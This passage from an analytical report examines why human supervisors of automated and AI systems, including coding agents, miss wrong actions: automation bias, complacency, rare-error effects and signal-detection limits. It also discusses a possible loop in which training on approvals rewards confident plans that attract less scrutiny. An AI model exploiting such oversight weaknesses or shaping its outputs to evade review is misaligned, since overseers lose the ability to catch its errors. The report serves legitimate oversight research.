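AI coding agents now put many people in this position every working day. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it asks permission before most actions that change something. The user can also let it proceed automatically and interrupt when something looks wrong. This is not quite a veto window, because no countdown precedes each step. The user stays on the loop and can stop the rest of the task, but a harmful command may run before she interrupts.

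Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of the agent's permission prompts. This could reflect habitual clicking, but careful users would also approve about 95% of proposals if 95% were good. A refusal doesn't necessarily mean the action was dangerous, since a programmer may prefer another method. Distinguishing careful approval from habit would require knowing how many harmful proposals users saw and how many of those they approved.

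*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, compares new and experienced users. New users used automatic approval for the agent's actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with around 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times. A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when needed.

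That explanation is plausible, and it counts against the view that people who stop approving actions also stop supervising. But a higher interruption rate doesn't establish that experienced users object to more of what the agent does, because it leaves out the refusals that beginners make at permission prompts. If a turn contained five prompts and a user refused each with a probability of 7%, she would refuse at least one in about 30% of turns. Five is an invented number and real refusals probably cluster, but the calculation shows that total objections could fall sharply even as the interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%.

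Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which give them more chances to interrupt in a single turn. Users who found the tool unreliable may have stopped using it before they became experienced. Users also interrupt for reasons other than error, for instance to add information or because the agent is slow.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent's improvement may explain the whole fall, since a better agent needs fewer corrections, but staff could also have stopped looking for some errors. Anthropic's two measures, interventions per session and interruptions per turn, count only the times somebody stepped in. They can't give the missed-veto rate, which also depends on how many wrong actions nobody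 stopped.

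## Automation bias and why supervisors let errors pass

A supervisor can have the evidence on her screen and enough time to use it, and still let a wrong action through. Researchers usually attribute this to automation bias or complacency. A complacent supervisor monitors a system too little because it has usually been reliable.

### Omission, commission and the missed veto

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the automation did not alert her, as when a pump operator overlooks the falling pressure from a burst main because the program raised no alarm. In a commission error, she follows a wrong direction from the automation, such as an instruction to shut down a healthy pump. Their example of how serious the consequences can be comes from a system without AI. The UK Post Office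 wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement because people believed a faulty accounting system over substantial evidence that it was wrong.

The type of error behind a missed veto depends on whether the supervisor read the system's announcement of the action. If she read it and accepted the action, she made a commission error, because in a veto design she follows the program by doing nothing. If she never looked, her error is closer to an omission, since no alarm indicated that the action was wrong.

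In most experiments on commission errors, people make the error by taking an action, such as pressing a button or changing an answer. A veto holder can let an error pass by doing nothing, which is easier. The error rates from those experiments may therefore underestimate how often veto holders let errors pass, though they come from different tasks and can't be applied directly.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

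The classic evidence comes from flight simulations by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students do a tracking task while watching gauges and responding to events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

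Students who had the aid missed 41% of the few events that it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

These figures cover only the events that the aid failed to announce, so they don't show whether it helped overall. Suppose that students with the aid catch every event it announces and miss 41% of the others, while students without it miss 3% of all events. The two groups miss the same number of events when the aid fails to announce about 7% of them (3/41). An aid that announces more than about 93% of events would therefore reduce total misses, even though it makes people much worse at catching the rest.

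In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that came without an alert. In another event, the display gave a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments stayed normal. All 21 pilots who received the warning shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none.

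Acting on a fire warning without waiting for confirmation may be sensible, because a real fire could destroy the aircraft. The false memories are more troubling, because a pump operator who wrongly let a shutdown go ahead might sincerely report that she had checked a second sensor. Asking supervisors is therefore a poor way to learn whether they verify announcements.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) reports that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Imposing accountability made no significant difference for the pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but that correlation doesn't show whether feeling accountable caused them to check more.

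### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this work and explains both kinds of error largely through attention. A supervisor with several jobs has to divide her attention among them. If the program has been right for months, checking it rarely turns anything up, so she spends the time on jobs where it makes a difference. When the program errs, she isn't looking at the gauge that would reveal it. Most of her lapses do no harm because the program is usually right, so she has little reason to start checking again.

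An operator can also look at a reading without taking it in. If she expects a leak, she may glance at a normal pressure reading and not notice that it is normal. The pilots' false memories fit this explanation.

Supervisors with technical knowledge can still stop paying attention. Jon McNeill was president of Tesla when he tested the company's Autopilot driver assistance in 2016. In an email quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, he said he got so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

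The attentional account predicts that people will monitor worse when other tasks compete for their attention and when the automation gives them no reason to stay wary. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested both predictions in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes. People who only had to watch the engine system caught nearly all the failures.

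*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that reports the same pattern for automation bias. People made significantly more errors with aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This means that a long good record, the usual argument for moving from approval to a veto, also makes the veto weaker.

The report's earlier model of the veto window gives a sense of the size. Suppose months of reliable operation lower the chance that the operator looks at an announcement from 0.8 to 0.5. A 30-second window then stops 34% of wrong actions instead of 54%, although neither the window nor the screen has changed. (Errors that are rare are also harder to detect for reasons other than complacency.)

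Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and they concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong directives.

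The results of that same experiment are more encouraging about training than the review's conclusion is. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced their commission errors, though not their omission errors. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that people checked an aid's advice more thoroughly if they had seen it fail during practice than if they had only heard that it might. Training may therefore help operators who read the announcements and are inclined to believe them, but there is less evidence that it helps operators who have stopped looking.

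### The irony of automation

Supervisors can't regain a lost skill as quickly as they can regain their attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then step in when something unusual happens, using skills she no longer practises.

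Suppose the pump operator used to diagnose 200 pressure drops a year. A program takes over and handles 196 correctly. The four it gets wrong are probably harder than average, and she now has to diagnose them with almost no recent practice. If the program improves and errs only once a year, the station is safer on most days, but the operator is less prepared to step in when the program fails.

A veto makes this worse in one respect, because the veto holder gets a finished diagnosis each time. Unless she works through the evidence herself, she practises only reading conclusions. An operator who takes over after a failure at least knows she has to diagnose something.

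Bainbridge also saw why an organisation might not notice the loss. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned the work by doing it manually and can rely on that knowledge for years, but their successors never acquire it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) gives evidence of skill loss. It compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors in Poland began using an AI system that flags possible growths. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. It also measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is related to, but different from, how well they catch the AI's mistakes.

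### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Much of the work on automation bias predates language models. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise a 2025 seminar talk in which Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many supposedly new problems of overseeing AI are not new. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves.

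The position paper reports no experiment on this claim. It cites the colonoscopy study and *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), which recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. The recordings were made while people had help with writing, so they can't show whether those people became worse at noticing a machine's errors. Someone who does less of the work would probably show less brain activity related to it anyway.

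*Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines how experienced developers supervise coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and they assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A veto holder who reads "leak detected, pump 3 will shut down" and checks nothing else is taking the same kind of shortcut. Other studies cited in the paper found that people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that a language model's answer was accurate. These findings are evidence that people oversee AI imperfectly, but they don't establish that people get worse at it the longer they do it.

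The paper relies partly on first-person accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post, as evidence that attention fades among people who oversee coding agents. Such accounts can suggest what to study, but people who are bored or fed up have more reason to post than others.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also argue that poor oversight could lead to worse oversight. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents by how often users approve their work. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it is short and confident. If developers count her approval as success, training will favour short, confident plans, which invite even less scrutiny. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it follows from a known weakness of training on approval. The loop is still a prediction, and they themselves call it "potential".

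They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. They reply that a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, often as part of a long plan that is already running. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. The first reply is persuasive about how hard the task is, but neither reply shows whether overseers get worse at it after a year of doing it.

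To test whether overseeing agents erodes the skill needed to catch their errors, researchers could assign some people to oversee agents and others to do the same work by hand, then compare how many agent errors each group catches several months later. The studies described here don't make that comparison. They support only the narrower claim that people who let AI do their work can lose practice and take shortcuts in checking it. Any loss of skill from overseeing probably comes from how passive the job is, so overseeing might even preserve skill if it required people to work out their own answers first.

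### Who switches to the machine's answer

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked whether knowing more about AI makes people rely on it more or less. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, and they chose at random whether the advice was right.

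People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On their account, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know more see its limits.

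The fall at the top of the background scale is less certain than the 16% figure suggests. That figure comes from a curve that Horowitz and Kahn fitted to the answers, using a background score from 0 to 1. Their published coefficients give 16% at a score of 1, but the highest score in their summary table is 0.86, where the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for complete beginners. The unadjusted rates also fall among people with more background, so the rise and fall may well be real, but the best-informed people didn't clearly rely on AI less than the least informed.

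A larger problem is that changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The measure counts people who changed from a wrong answer to a right one along with people who did the opposite. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, little better than chance. For someone who has just learned that she is guessing, following an extensively tested adviser is reasonable, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

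Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. For the easier rounds, they separated four outcomes: following wrong advice (which they call automation bias), rejecting right advice (which they call algorithm aversion), following right advice, and rejecting wrong advice. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9% of trials.

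Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians. They changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be part of the reason.

Training is one possible explanation. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed advice less. They also took the survey three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. People who change their answers less often will follow less bad advice, but they may also reject more good advice. The cadets adjusted their trust to the adviser's test record, which is better evidence of calibration because that record should affect trust.

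### Rejecting a system that is usually right

Supervisors can also trust automation too little and veto correct actions. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, including imperfect ones, before choosing whether to bet on the model or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

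This complicates the advice to let supervisors see the automation fail. A failure during practice can teach an operator the right lesson, which is to check the program more carefully, but it can also lead her to object more often without checking more, and so to stop correct shutdowns.

Often the operator would do best to defer even when she disagrees. Suppose that in the earlier invented case of 1,000 announced actions, 20 of them wrong, she checks each action independently and judges it correctly 90% of the time. She will object to 18 of the 20 wrong actions and 98 of the 980 right ones, so 98 of her 116 objections, or about 84%, will be mistaken. Stopping the action is still the better choice if letting a wrong action through does more than 5.4 times as much harm as stopping a right one (98/18). If the two do equal harm, she should let the program proceed unless she has stronger evidence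 than usual.

### Telling justified reliance from bias

Even a supervisor who checks optimally would miss some errors, so a wrong action that gets through does not prove that she was biased. In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour*, Moray (2003) made this objection to much of the research on complacency. He argued that before calling an operator complacent, researchers must work out how often she should look, given her other duties, and then show that she looked less often. The lack of such a standard also weakens the claim that complacency caused the drone operators' errors, and it makes approval rates for coding agents hard to interpret.

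A supervisor is justified in relying on the program when, given what she could have known at the time, deferring does less expected harm than objecting or checking further. This depends partly on how long a check takes. If she can read a second pressure sensor in three seconds and a wrong shutdown would cut off a hospital, she has little excuse for not looking. If the only check is a phone call that would take longer than the countdown, letting the program proceed may be the best she can do, and the fault is that the veto window is too short.

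When an operator vetoes reveals more about her oversight than how often she does. One operator might veto 40% of the program's announced actions when a second sensor contradicts it and 2% when the sensor agrees, so her reliance on the program depends on the evidence. Another might veto 5% in both cases. This second operator may have an excellent record because the program is nearly always right, but the evidence on her screen doesn't affect her decisions.

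By this standard, the students in the 1999 cockpit experiment provide better evidence of bias than the 9,000 people in the aircraft survey. The survey respondents had to weigh uncertain advice against their own unreliable judgement. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not, yet they followed the aid over the gauges 65% of the time. Reading the gauges took attention away from the tracking task, so workload may partly explain their error, but it doesn't justify trusting the aid over the gauges.

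## Why rare errors and rare threats are missed

An operator who reads every gauge, and trusts the gauges more than the program, can still let many wrong actions through because wrong actions are rare. This is partly sensible, since if only one shutdown in a hundred is wrong, a slightly odd pressure reading is more likely to be a quirk than a sign of a mistake by the program.

### Sensitivity and criterion

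Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory, which measures an observer's ability to tell two things apart separately from her readiness to report one of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. In a veto design, the signal is a wrong automated action.

The standard model treats the operator's impression of everything on her screen as a single number for how suspicious an announced action looks. Wrong actions tend to produce higher numbers than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap because sensors are noisy and situations vary. The model assumes that both sets of numbers follow bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the number above which the operator objects.

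Better sensors or a clearer screen can raise d′ and so reduce both kinds of error. Moving the criterion reduces one kind but increases the other. The attentive supervisor in the earlier example vetoed 16 of 20 wrong actions and 49 of 980 correct ones, which implies a d′ of about 2.5. A colleague with the same d′ and a stricter criterion might veto 10 of the wrong actions and only about 6 of the correct ones. A catch rate means little by itself because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who rejected everything would detect every error.

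### The best criterion

The operator should object when letting the action run would do more expected harm than stopping it. Let p be the share of announced actions that are wrong, and count correct outcomes as zero. Let β be how many times likelier the evidence must be under a wrong action than under a correct one before she objects. Its best value is given by:

ln β = ln[(1−p)/p] + ln[(cost of a wrong veto)/(cost of a missed veto)]

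For the two bell curves, the criterion is therefore d′/2 + (ln β)/d′ standard deviations above the average correct action. The table shows the results for d′ = 3 when both errors are equally bad.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Best criterion | Wrong actions missed | Correct actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 2.80 | 42% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% |
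| 0.1% | 3.80 | 79% | under 0.01% |

In every row, the operator is equally able to tell wrong actions from correct ones, and she uses the criterion that best suits the share of wrong actions. When 1% of 10,000 actions are wrong, she misses 51 of the 100 wrong actions and stops 12 correct ones. If she kept the criterion that suited a share of 50%, she would miss only 7 wrong actions but stop 661 correct ones.

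A missed veto and a wrong one rarely do equal harm, though. If the missed veto does 99 times as much, the two terms of the formula cancel at p = 1%. The best criterion returns to 1.5, and she misses 7% of wrong actions again. But about seven in eight of her objections are then mistaken, and she has to keep objecting in front of colleagues who can see that.

### Two rare events in automated defence

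A supervisor of automated defence deals with both rare attacks and rare wrong responses. Suppose a program guards a company's network and disconnects any computer that an intruder seems to control. It examines 10,000 events a month, of which 10 are real attacks. If it catches all 10 and misjudges one harmless event in a thousand, it announces about 20 disconnections a month, half of them wrong. For only 1% of announcements to be wrong, it would have to misjudge about one harmless event in 100,000. The supervisor would then see a wrong response about once in ten months.

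The two kinds of rarity can lead her to opposite mistakes. If she focuses on how rare attacks are, she will expect a false alarm and may veto a real defence, but if she focuses on how rarely the program is wrong, she may let it cut off a healthy computer. The p in the formula is the share of *announced* actions that are wrong, and she can't estimate it for a newly installed program, which has no record. She may also have to notice attacks that the program missed, with no announcement to prompt her.

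### Miss rates when targets are rare

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures and varied how often a tool was present. In another version, people looked for several kinds of target, some common and some rare. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar search with 20 young adults, half of whom could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key.

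Outside the laboratory, researchers used millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players were most likely to miss the rarest items, and *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* describes the relation between an item's frequency and its detection as logarithmic.

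| Search | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, one kind of target | 7% (in 50% of displays) | 30% (1%) |
| Wolfe and colleagues, mixed targets | 11% (44%) | 25% (10%), 52% (1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% (50%) | 19% (10%), 31% (2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% (50%) | 10% (10%), 10% (2%) |
| Airport Scanner players | 8% (over 1%) | 73% (under 0.15%) |

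*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required stronger evidence before reporting one. This criterion for reporting was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while people's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the larger studies found smaller shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

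### Do people allow for the cost of a miss?

When targets are rare, people should use a stricter criterion for reporting one unless misses are especially harmful, so a rise in misses doesn't by itself show that they search badly. Fleck and Mitroff's published averages allow a rough check. For the people who could not correct their answers, the rates of misses and false alarms imply a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, so the whole rise in misses seems to come from a change of criterion. When 2% of displays held a tool, their β was about 170, whereas the best value would have been 49 if misses and false alarms were equally bad.

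These people behaved as though a false alarm were more than three times as bad as a miss, although Fleck and Mitroff had told them to treat the task like airport security and said it was imperative to miss no tools. The estimate is fragile because it rests on about six false alarms in 9,800 displays without a tool. Also, nobody lost money or got hurt over a missed tool. Still, the estimate suggests that telling people to be careful shifts their criterion far less than would be needed if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

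In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but how often a target appeared had more influence. Danger alone doesn't seem to help. In *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, people missed rare threatening targets as readily as other rare ones. An operator may know that a wrong shutdown could cut off a hospital and still base her threshold for flagging one on how rarely she has seen it happen.

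### Strict judgement, early quitting or a hasty finger

People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner, as well as because their criterion is strict. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that rarity also lowers the quitting threshold, the point at which people give up looking. Their observers answered "absent" sooner when targets were rare, but took just as long to find the targets they did find. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports this with eye-tracking, reporting that people look at fewer objects in each display as prevalence falls.

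Fleck and Mitroff argued that people miss rare targets because, after hundreds of empty displays, they press "absent" before they can act on what they have seen. When people could correct their last answer, 94% of their corrections were of misses, and the rise in misses with rarity was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that some misses are slips in responding, but weaker evidence that rarity has no other effect, because the group had only ten people and their miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%.

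The mixed-target result is also hard to explain as a slip of the hand. One kind of target appeared in 44% of those displays, so people were often pressing "present", yet they still missed half of the rarest kind. With realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect. The causes probably differ between tasks. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation in searches of changing displays, which resemble a control-room screen more than still photographs do.

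The cause of a miss matters to a supervisor because a slip of the hand is mainly a danger when an action needs approval. A habitual click on "approve" starts the action at once. With a veto, an operator who dismisses an announcement at second 8 and has a doubt at second 15 can still press Stop, much as Fleck and Mitroff's participants could reverse an answer.

That protection depends on the length of the window, so quitting early matters most when the window is short. Suppose the operator checks two of five gauges in 8 seconds and turns away. A 30-second window leaves 22 seconds in which a late doubt or a colleague's remark could bring her back to the screen. A 10-second window leaves only 2, so the other three gauges will probably go unchecked. Caruso and colleagues found that time limits made no reliable difference to the shift in criterion, but they add that experiments with strict deadlines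 often use simpler displays. A longer window gives the operator a chance to look again, but it doesn't make her look more thoroughly. In several of the experiments on rare targets, forcing people to wait before answering did not solve the problem.

### Hours on watch

Rare targets are harder to detect late in a shift. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. His laboratory studies, from 1948 onwards, showed that the chance of detecting a brief target falls as time on watch increases, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

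Since the early 1960s, researchers have debated whether tired watchers lose sensitivity, adopt a stricter criterion or do both. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews this debate. The usual experiments are badly suited to settling it. A loss of sensitivity should increase false alarms, while a stricter criterion should reduce them. But people watching for rare targets give almost no false alarms to begin with, so the rate can't fall much further. As *Beyond detection rate* explains, the two causes then look the same. A utility would have the same difficulty diagnosing a tiring operator from her vetoes if she almost never stopped a correct action.

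Mackworth's results don't transfer directly to a veto window. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that targets in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, while a radiologist's image stays up until she moves on. An announced action is between the two, since it stays on the screen until the countdown ends, and an alarm can call attention to it. Vigilance probably declines more in the network supervisor's other duty, noticing an attack that the program has not announced.

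### When rarity makes people object more

Some experiments have found the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. In a 2018 study by David Levari and colleagues, people judged whether dots on a scale from blue to purple were blue. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call ambiguous dots blue. People also widened their definitions of threatening faces and unethical research proposals as these became rare.

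*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) traced the difference to whether people learn if they were right. The researchers cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% without announcing the change. People who got feedback after every dot became stricter about what counted as blue, and people who got none became more lenient. Their ability to tell the colours apart (d′) hardly changed in either case. One explanation is that people without feedback notice only that they have stopped saying "blue" and try to make up for it, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

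By analogy, the two supervisors in this section might change in different ways as their programs improve. The pump operator usually finds out within the hour whether a shutdown was right, so she will probably object less and less. The network supervisor may never learn whether an intruder controlled a disconnected computer, and she might start objecting to small oddities she would once have ignored.

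The analogy is uncertain because the widening has been less reliable in searches than in simple sorting. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and on blood cells in which removing feedback eliminated the strictness but did not make people lenient. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found the ordinary effect, but they had told people before each set how rare the targets would be. The effect seems to depend on how common people believe the targets are, and feedback is one way they learn this.

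### Bursts of targets and inserted threats

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven manipulations that Wolfe's group tried in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one, short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, increased the detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms, as a more lenient criterion would. Other researchers tried showing people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at, or filming them as they searched, but neither reduced the effect.

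Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested a burst of frequent threats on 125 new airport security officers. The officers screened five sets of bags. Threats appeared in at most 5% of bags, except in the fourth set, where half the bags held one and the officers got feedback. The officers found a larger share of the threats in that set, and according to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the improvement carried over to the last set, when threats were rare again. By then the officers had also practiced on four sets, which may account for some of the gain.

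Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screener when she has found one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Airports use it mainly to train and monitor screeners. It plausibly also helps them find real threats, but that direct benefit is still more inferred than measured.

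*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of inserted targets. Students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped them find more of the Ts in the original 250. The extra displays worked about equally well whether they came in a burst, with a T in half of them, or were scattered throughout, with a T in all of them. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, inserted targets raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, removing about a quarter of the misses.

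Becker and colleagues attribute the gain to better discrimination because false alarms did not rise. As in the vigilance studies, however, a rise could have been too small to detect. If false alarms start at 1%, a criterion shift large enough to produce the gain would raise them only to about 1.8%, or roughly one extra false alarm per student. The eye-tracking is better evidence of improved discrimination. Students' eyes went first to shapes that resembled the targets inserted most often, and they overlooked fewer targets altogether, though they did not inspect more items.

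The drawback for a veto is that people learn to look for the kinds of errors the test items contain. When every inserted target was a T, students got no better at finding the other target, an O. If a utility inserts false leaks caused by broken sensors, its operator may become quicker to suspect a sensor but no better at noticing that the program has misread a maintenance schedule. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, found that the time people need to find targets affects how long they keep searching when there is none, so easy test items could even teach an operator to stop checking early.

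The number of test items needed is also a problem. Adding the 50 scattered displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If 10 of every 1,000 announced actions are wrong, reaching 25% would require adding 320 invented wrong actions. Each would use some of the operator's time, and the system must not run it if she misses it. Fewer test items may still help, but their effect on an operator facing a countdown is unknown.

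It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The screeners kept it for one further set of bags. *How one block of trials influences the next* also found that prevalence and feedback in one block affect decisions in the next, but a block is much shorter than months of ordinary work. The carry-over can also be harmful. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people who had become strict about reporting targets while getting feedback on rare ones tended to stay strict after the feedback stopped. An operator who trains once a year and then sees eleven months of correct shutdowns will probably lose the benefit, so a utility would have to keep inserting test items, as airports do.

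Even then, inserted test cases don't always work better than other remedies. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. An older method is to exaggerate how many targets people have missed, which can make them more willing to report one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a recent success with it. But this method requires lying to the operator about her record, and if she believes the lie, she may stop correct actions she would otherwise have let through.

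## Whether explanations from the machine help the supervisor

Showing the operator a reason beside each announced action may also help her. If the message is only "pump 3 will shut down", she has to work out the program's reason from the gauges. If it also includes "pressure at sensor 7 fell by 30%", she knows where to look and may judge the shutdown faster and more accurately. Researchers in explainable AI, who study how to show people why a model produced its output, have run many experiments to test whether such explanations help.

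In most studies of AI explanations, an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice, which is closer to approval than to a veto. But the researchers worry about the same kind of mistake. They call accepting a wrong recommendation over-reliance, which in a veto design means failing to veto a wrong action.

### What an explanation has to do

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's recommendation. Explanations can also serve other purposes, such as debugging a model or meeting a legal duty. The paper gives the example of an AI that claims a maze has a path to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check the claim. If the AI draws its path, she can check much more quickly by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld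 compare this to the NP-complete problems of computer science, whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

Most explanations don't work this way. A common kind, called feature importance, shows how much each input influenced the output. At the water utility, it might read "sensor 7 contributed 80% of the leak score". That may describe the calculation accurately, but the operator would see the same line if sensor 7 were broken. If the screen showed that sensor 7 reads 2.1 bar while sensor 8, on the same pipe, reads 4.0, she would see at once that something needs checking.

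Even an explanation the supervisor can check may answer only part of the question. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. A broken sensor discredits the program's evidence for a leak, but the pipe may still be leaking. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. They expect that drawing one path would not help, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. If the leak is real but shutting down the pump might do more harm than leaving it on, more proof of the leak doesn't help the pump operator, because she needs to see what each choice would do.

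Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three the pair also did better when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score without an explanation. The pattern fits their argument well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Two of the five successes used interactive explanations, so the interaction itself may have helped.

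### Three experiments on over-reliance

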